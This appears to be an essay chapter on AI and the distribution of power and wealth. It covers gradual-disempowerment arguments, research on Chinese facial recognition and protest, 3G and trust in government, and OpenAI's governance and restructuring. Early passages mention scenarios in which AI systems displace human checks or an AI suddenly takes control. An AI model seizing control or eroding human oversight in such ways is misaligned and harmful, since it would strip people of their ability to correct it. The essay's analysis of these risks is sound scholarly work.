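Drago and Laine worry mostly that the powerful will neglect everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that people in general could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if nobody intends it.

One argument is that institutions respond to people partly because they need people to work and take part in them. A clerk who thinks a rule is cruel can complain to a manager, apply it leniently or tell a journalist. A shop that treats its customers badly loses them. People are unlikely to notice when these checks disappear, because most of them were never designed.

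A city might use AI to process applications for housing benefit. If this saves money, a few years later the city might also use AI to decide appeals, and then to audit the results. Each decision is reasonable, and the system does what its designers intended. But eventually the city employs nobody who has met an applicant, and if a rule starts making families homeless, the mayor may learn of it only from statistics that the same systems produce. If businesses, newspapers and ministries all did the same, people might no longer be able to change course.

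Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. It could happen without a hostile AI, a sudden breakthrough or a deliberate seizure of power. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent it. They call for regulation, international coordination and much more research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is doubtful because if millions of people lost their jobs, they would buy less, and AI companies and their customers would lose revenue. Voters would probably also object long before they became powerless, and they could elect a government that restricted AI. Many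 AI researchers fear a faster catastrophe, in which an AI system suddenly takes control, and that would leave no time for these reactions.

A slow process can still be hard to stop if each step benefits the person who takes it. A mayor who kept human clerks would have to raise taxes or cut another service, and voters might disapprove. So the critique is a reason to think the outcome is less likely, but it doesn't rule it out. Neither side can yet point to a society in which most institutions run without people, so both rely on mechanisms that are plausible but unmeasured.

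### Where AI differs from oil

Oil has to be extracted where it lies, so the government of that territory can usually claim a share of the income. An AI company, however, can serve customers in many countries from datacentres in one. If most AI income went to American and Chinese companies, few governments elsewhere could fund themselves from it. Other governments would lose income tax revenue as their citizens lost jobs, and would have to tax foreign companies or the local businesses that had saved on wages. Their position would be closer to that of oil-producing countries before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profits. They might be unable to afford to help their people, which is a different problem from having no reason to help them.

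Competition could also prevent AI from producing much rent. Oil exporters have tried to keep prices high by coordinating through the OPEC cartel, whereas AI companies compete with each other for customers. If an AI service costs $20 to run and does work that used to cost $70 in wages, a monopolist could charge almost $70 for it, while several equally good competitors would push the price towards $20. The $50 difference would go to their customers, and then perhaps to the public through cheaper goods. Drago and Laine's prediction that AI developers will become the new rentiers therefore depends on a few of them staying well ahead of the rest.

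But low prices don't help workers keep their bargaining power, as the handloom weavers found, and cheaper goods are little use to someone with no income. As Drago and Laine point out, land, energy and factories would remain valuable, so their owners could collect rent even if AI developers could not. Competition changes who gets rich, but it doesn't refute the fourth step of their argument.

AI income might also be a much larger share of the economy than oil income has been in most countries. In Mehlum and colleagues' model, if resource income were nine times as large as all other profits, institutional quality would have to be at least 9/10 to stop people from abandoning production for grabbing. The model concerns entrepreneurs in developing countries, so the number is only an illustration. But it suggests that institutions good enough for oil might not be good enough for AI, because companies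 and officials would have far more to gain from bending the rules.

The best reason for optimism is that people may keep the vote after they lose their economic importance. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers, and a jobless majority would have even more votes.

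But elections work only if officials, police and soldiers carry out the result. If AI systems did these jobs, an election would matter only as long as whoever controlled the systems chose to respect it. No oil-rich democracy, including Norway, has been in this situation.

The evidence from oil therefore supports part of the power-first view. Institutions make a large difference if they exist before the money arrives, and are much harder to build afterwards, when the people who receive the money can use it to resist. But Norway already had elections, courts and honest officials before it drilled for oil, and it used them to decide who would benefit, without first needing a revolution or a new class of owners. Other democracies could do the same with AI, for example by creating a public fund that owns shares in AI companies.

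## Facial recognition and protest in China

Oman's sultan shared his oil income partly because his people might otherwise have revolted. A government that can identify protesters quickly, or deter them from gathering, has less reason to share. The most careful measurements of whether AI gives governments this ability come from China. The Communist Party had already ruled there for more than sixty years when police forces began buying large numbers of facial-recognition systems.

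Many economists think that autocracy and innovation conflict, because rulers may seize successful businesses and fear the changes that new technology brings. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition is an exception by examining whether it helps China's regime control unrest and whether the regime's purchases help the firms that make it.

### Unrest, contracts and software

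The economists measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 local protests, demands and threats (such as threats of a boycott) in China between 2014 and 2020. Censors may have hidden others, but the economists argue that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, perhaps because Beijing can learn from them what local officials are doing. The results are also similar for protests, demands and threats, although some of these are more politically sensitive than others.

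To identify purchases, they searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, and the economists used these registrations to count each firm's products. They trained a neural network to sort the products into government, commercial and general software. It identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, so the totals are more reliable than the breakdown by customer.

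### Unrest leads to purchases

The economists compared prefectures, administrative areas usually centred on a city, from quarter to quarter. Roughly 18 additional unrest events in a prefecture (one standard deviation) led to 0.7 additional police contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest began. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs.

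Unrest and purchases could still rise together without either causing the other. For example, a fast-growing city might have both more land disputes and a larger police budget. Controlling for local income, population and government revenue made little difference to the result, but cities can differ in ways that nobody has recorded.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather to test whether unrest caused police to buy facial recognition. When people protest somewhere in China, discontent may also be high in many other places, and local weather affects where people protest. The economists used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was one of the strongest. They then looked only at the part of unrest that these conditions predicted. Weather alone gives police no reason to buy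 facial recognition, so if purchases rise after weather-related unrest, the unrest probably caused them.

Purchases did rise, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure divides the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. The effect seems real, though probably closer to the original 0.2.

The method works only if the weather affects purchases through unrest alone. A flood could also affect them by damaging the local economy, although controlling for income and government revenue didn't change the result. Weather also predicts local unrest poorly by itself, so the method depends heavily on when people protest elsewhere in the country.

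### Purchases weaken later unrest

It would be misleading to compare unrest in cities with a lot of facial recognition and cities with little, because police buy the systems where they expect trouble. The economists instead asked how strongly each prefecture reacted to weather that favours protest. Measuring everything in standard deviations, they estimated that

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI above the average

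In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought many cameras along with the software, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference.

The figure of 0.23 is fairly uncertain. In the simplest version of the test, it is significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten. It is significant at the 5% level when the economists control for population.

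They also tried to rule out other explanations. One possibility was that well-run cities buy more technology of every kind and also give people less to protest about, but facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no detectable effect on unrest. A history of unrest did not change how a prefecture reacted to the weather, and controlling for police hiring left the result almost unchanged.

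Although the weather is random, local governments choose how much police AI to buy, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of the technology from those of their other actions. A city that buys facial recognition after a protest may also arrest the organisers or settle some of their complaints. Closer police surveillance might also discourage people from talking to journalists, so that fewer events appear in the news. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

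The study's data on police jobs show that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, measured example of AI reducing the number of people a government needs to maintain control, though it is a long way from AI replacing soldiers and officials altogether.

The study measures unrest but not whether officials became less generous once they had less to fear from protests, so this part of the power-first view remains untested.

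### Police contracts lead to new software

Beraja and colleagues followed the firms before and after their first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. They call these contracts politically motivated, though they infer the motive from the timing. Within two years, the firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

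A police contract can give a firm data as well as money. A firm that has trained its software on street-camera video can use what it learned in a product for shops, and selling that product does not use up the data.

The firms might simply have been well connected, so the economists compared them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still produced almost ten more products. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced the difference to about four, which was not statistically significant. However, a version of the analysis based on the weather gave a similar figure that was significant. The economists think that adjusting for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure. They may be right, but it remains unclear how much of the effect came from the data and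 how much from the money.

Contracted firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Nearby firms without contracts did not appear to produce less. But the study covers only facial-recognition firms, so it would not show whether their growth drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. The economists acknowledge that many of the new products were small improvements.

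### Rulers and technology helping each other

These findings suggest a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI reduces unrest, and the sales help firms develop better AI. The economists use the term "AI-tocracy" for a country where this cycle continues. In such a country, new technology strengthens the rulers, so they have good reason to support it.

The same findings imply that the cycle may have a limit, because the police have less reason to buy more facial recognition if it prevents unrest. A government might keep buying anyway, or firms might find customers abroad. The study measures each part of the cycle separately, so it does not show how long the whole cycle would last.

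Frey's claim that concentrated power holds back innovation looks too general in light of this result. But facial recognition may be an especially easy case for an autocracy, because the goal is clear and the state owns much of the necessary data. For Chinese AI as a whole, *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a trade-off in which surveillance gives researchers more data while censorship and control discourage creative work. China could therefore lead in facial recognition and still fall behind in fields that depend more on open discussion.

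The commercial products support the technology-first view, since firms and their customers gained without political reform. But the contracts that helped produce these gains also made it harder for people to demand reform.

### Exports to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), examines 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from companies' announcements and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215.

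China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias. American firms may be less willing to announce sales to dictators, which could hide a similar bias, but comparing China with the rest of the world excluding the United States gave similar results.

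Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, their chance of buying some that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases by mature democracies did not rise with unrest, and neither did sales of American systems.

The effect on politics is much less certain. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese systems during unrest, but not in mature democracies that did the same. The economists don't conclude that the imports caused the decline, because a ruler who wants more control may both buy surveillance systems and interfere with elections. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons when unrest rose.

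One of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 other countries. Only six countries made the change, so the difference could be due to chance. If chance alone had decided which six, at most one would have been a heavier importer about 11% of the time.

IBM, Microsoft and Google have each restricted sales of facial recognition, and limits on surveillance later became an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. But elections also deteriorated in autocracies and weak democracies that imported American systems during unrest, though this estimate is less precise. Restrictions by a few companies may therefore mainly affect which supplier a government uses, with less effect on what the government can do.

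### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Other technologies have weakened the people in power. The third generation of mobile networks, or 3G, was the first to let people browse the web freely and share videos on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of 3G's expansion with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

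The study compared how opinion changed in regions of the same country that received 3G at different times. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access during the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and increased the share who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. If the effect is proportional, extending coverage from nobody to everybody would reduce confidence by about 6.4 points.

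Guriev and colleagues checked whether companies had built networks first in regions that were already turning against the government, and found no sign of this in the years before 3G arrived. They also used the weather, as the Chinese study did, but to predict how quickly networks spread. Lightning causes power surges that damage equipment, so networks spread more slowly in regions with frequent storms. Comparing regions by their lightning gave the same conclusion. 3G did not change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they can see for themselves. This suggests that 3G changed opinion by giving people information they could not easily get elsewhere.

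3G reduced confidence in government only in countries with an uncensored internet, even though it brought more people online everywhere. The effect was stronger where the internet was uncensored but the government controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people had no other independent source of news. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased confidence in the government. Citizens there may have discovered that their government was better than they had thought.

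The change in opinion also affected elections. In 102 parliamentary elections across 33 European democracies, the average regional expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

These results show that a technology can take votes from incumbents without any prior change in who owns or governs, which is evidence against a strict power-first view. They do not show that voters ended up with more say or better governments. Better information about corruption probably explains part of the change, but false stories spread through the same networks, as when Jair Bolsonaro's campaign spread them on a massive scale through WhatsApp in Brazil's 2018 election.

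### What separates the two technologies

Facial recognition helps the government learn about citizens, which is the reverse of what 3G did. Ownership of the equipment also matters, because millions of people bought their own phones and could use them without asking the authorities. Protesters could in principle use facial recognition to identify police officers, but they don't have thousands of street cameras or a database of official photographs.

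These differences don't determine the political outcome on their own, however. Governments that censored the internet could let 3G spread without losing public confidence, so its political effects depended on rules that those in power controlled. In Winner's terms, 3G resembles the tomato harvester more than the atomic bomb. Facial recognition suits centralised control better, but its effects may also depend on existing institutions, since mature democracies imported it without a measurable decline in the quality of their elections.

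Democracies also use these systems on their own citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI enables authoritarianism, cites British government documents on live facial recognition as well as research on repression in Xinjiang. A police force that uses the technology to find a murderer could also use it to find the organisers of a march. In a democracy, courts, journalists and voters can object to the second use, but that protection could disappear if those institutions did.

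As with oil, existing institutions made a large difference, but countries didn't need new owners or rulers to benefit. A free internet was enough for 3G to expose corruption, even where the government controlled the traditional press.

### From faces to language

The Chinese study covers unrest up to 2020 and the export data end in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither measures the effects of language models, but the results suggest how these models could change the balance of power.

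Censorship is the clearest example. A filter that searches for forbidden words misses a protester who calls a march a picnic, and a human censor can read only a limited number of posts. A language model can classify millions of posts using their context. Governments that previously found thorough censorship too expensive might be able to afford it. If so, mobile internet would no longer expose corruption in some of the countries where it once did.

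Language models could also help citizens, for instance by explaining a leaked budget to someone with no accounting training. This depends on who controls the model. A government can order a chatbot company to avoid certain subjects, and people who get most of their news from that chatbot might never notice what was missing. The government would find it harder to control an open model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

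In the Chinese data, facial recognition reduced the hiring of patrol officers, but police departments still needed desk officers to interpret its results. Language models could make desk officers easier to replace too, by summarising reports, connecting names across databases and suggesting whom to question. That would leave fewer people who could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

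## OpenAI's early promises about control and profit

Norway had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived, and OpenAI's founders tried something similar within one organisation. Before advanced AI existed, they set out who would control it and who would profit from it. They began in 2015, so there is now more than a decade of evidence on how well such promises last.

### A nonprofit, a charter and a cap

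OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, it promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the directors chose their own successors and donors had no vote. The main outsiders who could challenge the board were state attorneys general, who supervise charities and can sue them.

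In 2018 OpenAI published a charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI says that its primary duty is to humanity and that it will avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and the charter gives outsiders no way to enforce the promise.

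By 2019 OpenAI needed more computing power than donations could buy, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. On paper, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and investors could not overrule it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

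Suppose investors put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment. They could receive at most $1 trillion. If the company paid out $5 trillion in profits, the investors would get $1 trillion and the nonprofit $4 trillion, or 80%. If it paid out only $500 billion, the investors could take all of it. The cap would cost investors nothing unless the company succeeded on a scale that no company ever had.

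OpenAI weakened the promise before dropping it. Press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases, the cap in this example would be about 619 times the investment, or $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from the same $5 trillion.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three who did not work there. They had the legal power to dismiss him. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did.

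Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, also signed. The employees probably had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

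The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not run a laboratory without researchers or the computers and money that Microsoft supplied. The employees had no vote, but they had power because they were hard to replace, as handloom weavers were in 1805. If AI could do their research, a future board could remove a chief executive and keep the company running, and a future chief executive could ignore employees who objected to what the company was doing.

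This was only one test, and the board handled it badly. It gave almost no explanation and had no successor ready who was acceptable to the staff. Directors who could point to a documented danger might have kept more support. Still, anyone who later joined the board knew what had happened to the last directors who used its main power. The Decoder reports that leading researchers, including Jan Leike, left over the following months, warning that the company was putting growth ahead of safety.

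### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI next proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware could object because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California could object because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the elected attorney general of a state with about a million people, was therefore negotiating on behalf of people everywhere.

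Her office opened a review in October 2024 and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. After she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and proposed one that kept the nonprofit in charge. Both officials agreed not to object, and OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025.

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. It controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company that has ordinary shareholders but whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own conventional stock, so their returns are no longer capped. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold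 after 15 years. OpenAI describes the number of extra shares only as "significant".

The table compares what the nonprofit would receive in the earlier example, where the cap stops investors at $1 trillion. It leaves out the warrant and any new shares.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the 2019 cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
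| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

This would be a good exchange for an ordinary charity, which would be giving up money it will probably never receive for a stake it can use now. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. But the founders had been worried about the extreme case, in which the nonprofit would now get much less.

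### What the attorneys general secured

The conditions are in Delaware's announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. These matter most for control:

- The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
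- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the Group but can attend its board meetings.
- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself.

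A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This improves on the charter because an official with legal authority can now take OpenAI to court over specific terms.

But the protections have two large gaps. The rule against considering shareholders' interests covers safety and security, but not what OpenAI charges, which governments it sells to or how it shares its profits. And the Foundation's control depends on special shares, called Class N, which its own board may give up. The memorandum gives California notice of such a decision and three weeks to respond, but no explicit veto.

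The two boards also overlap. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the Group, and OpenAI promised only that a second director besides Kolter would leave the Group's board within a year. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that the Foundation can overrule the Group only if directors reverse a decision they have already made. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he argues, there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, although its failure supports his argument. OpenAI has since paused some training over safety, but a pause announced by the company doesn't show whether the committee could force one on unwilling managers.

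Microsoft's earlier licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models, and that an independent panel must verify that AGI has been reached. So the board can no longer withhold the most important technology from OpenAI's largest investor by declaring that AGI exists.

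### The need for capital

OpenAI says it needed the new structure to raise money and keep talented staff. The amounts involved make this believable. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, and in March 2026 it raised $122 billion in a single round. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. If OpenAI had kept the cap and run out of money, a company with no such promises might have taken its place, and the nonprofit would have controlled a laboratory with little influence.

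The argument is stronger for removing the cap than for removing the nonprofit's control. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 while the cap was in force, so capped returns could attract a lot of money, though perhaps not $122 billion. OpenAI also proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general stopped it, and investors invested anyway. Either they never needed the nonprofit to give up control, or they agreed with Weissman that its control meant little.

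Critics can reply that the early promises were supposed to hold even when OpenAI needed money. The founders gave up almost nothing by renouncing profits in 2015, because there were none, but ten years later the same promise stood in the way of tens of billions of dollars. If a promise lasts only until breaking it becomes lucrative enough, it is little help in predicting who will benefit from transformative AI.

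### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that by the time of the trial he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring.

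Musk's case depended on what OpenAI had promised him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he claimed to have donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. At an early hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer answered that the relationship was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). Musk's position was also weaker because he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself in early 2018, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* recounts.

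On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. As a result, the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

Musk said he would appeal. Normally he can do so only after the court has decided the whole case, and his competition claims are still open, so he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case into August 2026, reports that the court had not granted this and that he had not yet filed an appeal. The judge has expressed doubts about the competition claims because rivalry in AI is fierce. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she appointed a mediator in July. Musk's companies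 also have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, which is set for trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

Neither competition dispute depends on whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. Unless Musk wins an appeal, only the attorneys general are well placed to raise that question again. They have already agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI told them the truth.

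### New investors and a stock market listing

OpenAI still needs a great deal of money. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By November it had raised $15 billion in a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. If its cash falls as fast as those losses suggest, the $15 billion will last about four months. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled back after AI shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

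Each funding round reduces the Foundation's share of future profits unless it buys new shares too. If the $852 billion valuation in March included the new money, that round alone would have cut a 26% stake to about 22%. The Foundation would still appoint the directors, because its Class N shares carry that right regardless of the size of its stake. Investors can't dismiss the board, but they have informal influence because the company spends more than it earns and they can refuse to fund the next round.

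In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out while it is private. Later reports expect a listing in 2027. Under the present rules, people who bought the shares would not choose the directors. As shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation, though, they could sue the directors under Delaware law for neglecting its public purpose if together they owned at least $2 million of stock. But most shareholders will want higher profits, and the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot sue unless they buy shares.

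Anthropic, which filed for its own listing in 2026, protects control in a different way. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose five trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Public investors will have little say in either company. That may protect their missions from the stock market, but it also leaves control of two frontier developers with very few people, none of them elected by outsiders.

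### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a commitment similar to OpenAI's cap that any AI developer could sign. A company would agree in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became so large that only transformative AI could explain them. The proposal measures profits against world economic output, so a company would owe nothing for normal business success.

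A schedule of this kind works like income tax bands. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, and a company has agreed to give away:

- nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output ($100 billion);
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% ($100 billion to $1 trillion);
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10% ($1 trillion to $10 trillion);
- 50% of anything above that.

If the company made $2 trillion in profit in a year, it would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. That totals $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit. Shared equally among eight billion people, the money would be $26 each, although it would go much further if it went only to the poorest.

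O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that companies would sign because the promise costs little when enormous profits are unlikely, and brings goodwill from employees, governments and the public. This is true, but it was also true of OpenAI's cap, which the company dropped while it was still making losses. Companies that signed could also avoid paying, for example by spending their profits on new datacentres or letting a partner that had not signed collect them. Competition alone might keep every company below the threshold. Ten companies that each earned $100 billion would owe nothing on combined profits of $1 trillion.

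### Public funds, public stakes and taxes

In 2026 attention shifted from what companies might give away later to public ownership now. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to start a public wealth fund, which would share returns from AI with citizens. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a broader plan by Altman in which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) would each give the US government a 5% stake, worth about $800 billion in total at recent prices.

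Hill and Menke calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $410 per American per year. The fund would then be empty. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends only what it earns. It would pay much less at first, about $94 per American per year if it spent 4% of $800 billion annually.

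Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the companies' shares. A 50% stake in the same six would be worth about $8 trillion, and a 4% payout would come to about $940 a person. President Trump also supports some form of public stake, and his government already holds shares in Intel and IBM. But Stan (2026) notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism exists for giving Americans equity in AI companies.

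In October Anthropic offered 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund. At the valuations investors were discussing in November, that stake would be worth $60 billion to $65 billion, or less than $200 per American. Musk said he would give every child in the country one share in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* values a share at about $150 and asks who would control Anthropic's fund. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. The suspicion is reasonable, since a government that owns part of a company loses money when it blocks one of that company's models.

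A stake in the profits also doesn't necessarily bring control. Even if the government owned half of OpenAI's ordinary shares, the Foundation would still appoint every director unless Congress changed that too. If a public stake did come with control, it would strengthen whoever was in government, as the nationalisation of oil appears to have done. The proposals under discussion mostly concern income, so they would change who benefits much more than who makes decisions.

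The economist Kaushik Basu is more concerned with who decides. He thinks the most realistic danger is that a handful of very wealthy people will use their control of powerful AI to end democracy. Writing in Mint, he calls for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, both to reduce their power and to raise money for people below a certain income. He doesn't propose a rate, but the effect on their power depends on it. A fortune of $700 billion that earns 10% a year would grow to about $1.8 trillion in ten years, or almost $1.5 trillion with a 2% annual wealth tax. Stopping its growth would take a tax of about 9% a year. A low rate could therefore pay for generous benefits but barely reduce the concentration of power that worries Basu.

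One advantage of a tax over a company's promise is that the company can't cancel it. But a legislature can, and the people who would pay the tax have the money and motive to persuade legislators to repeal it.

### What would make a promise binding

OpenAI's history suggests that a promise to share the gains from AI needs definite, written terms and somebody whose job is to check them every year. Musk had no written contract, and Fortune (2025) quotes the principle that without one a donor cannot control whether a nonprofit converts to a for-profit company. He also waited too long to sue. "Benefit all of humanity" is too vague to check, but a court can decide whether a company transferred 5% of its shares by a certain date.

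Whoever enforces a promise should not be someone who would gain by dropping it. OpenAI's directors could remove the profit cap because they had the authority to change that promise, and the Foundation's board can still give up its Class N shares. It would be safer to require the consent of a court or an attorney general as well. Directors would also find it easier to refuse the company's requests if they sat only on the Foundation's board and had their own staff and lawyers.

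Handing over assets early is safer still. Once an independent fund owns shares, the company can't get them back without the fund's agreement or a change in the law, whereas a promise to donate future profits leaves the money with the company until the temptation to keep it is greatest. But a fund that receives 5% today gives up the possibility of a much larger share of an extreme windfall. A fund could hold both shares now and a windfall clause that its own trustees can enforce.

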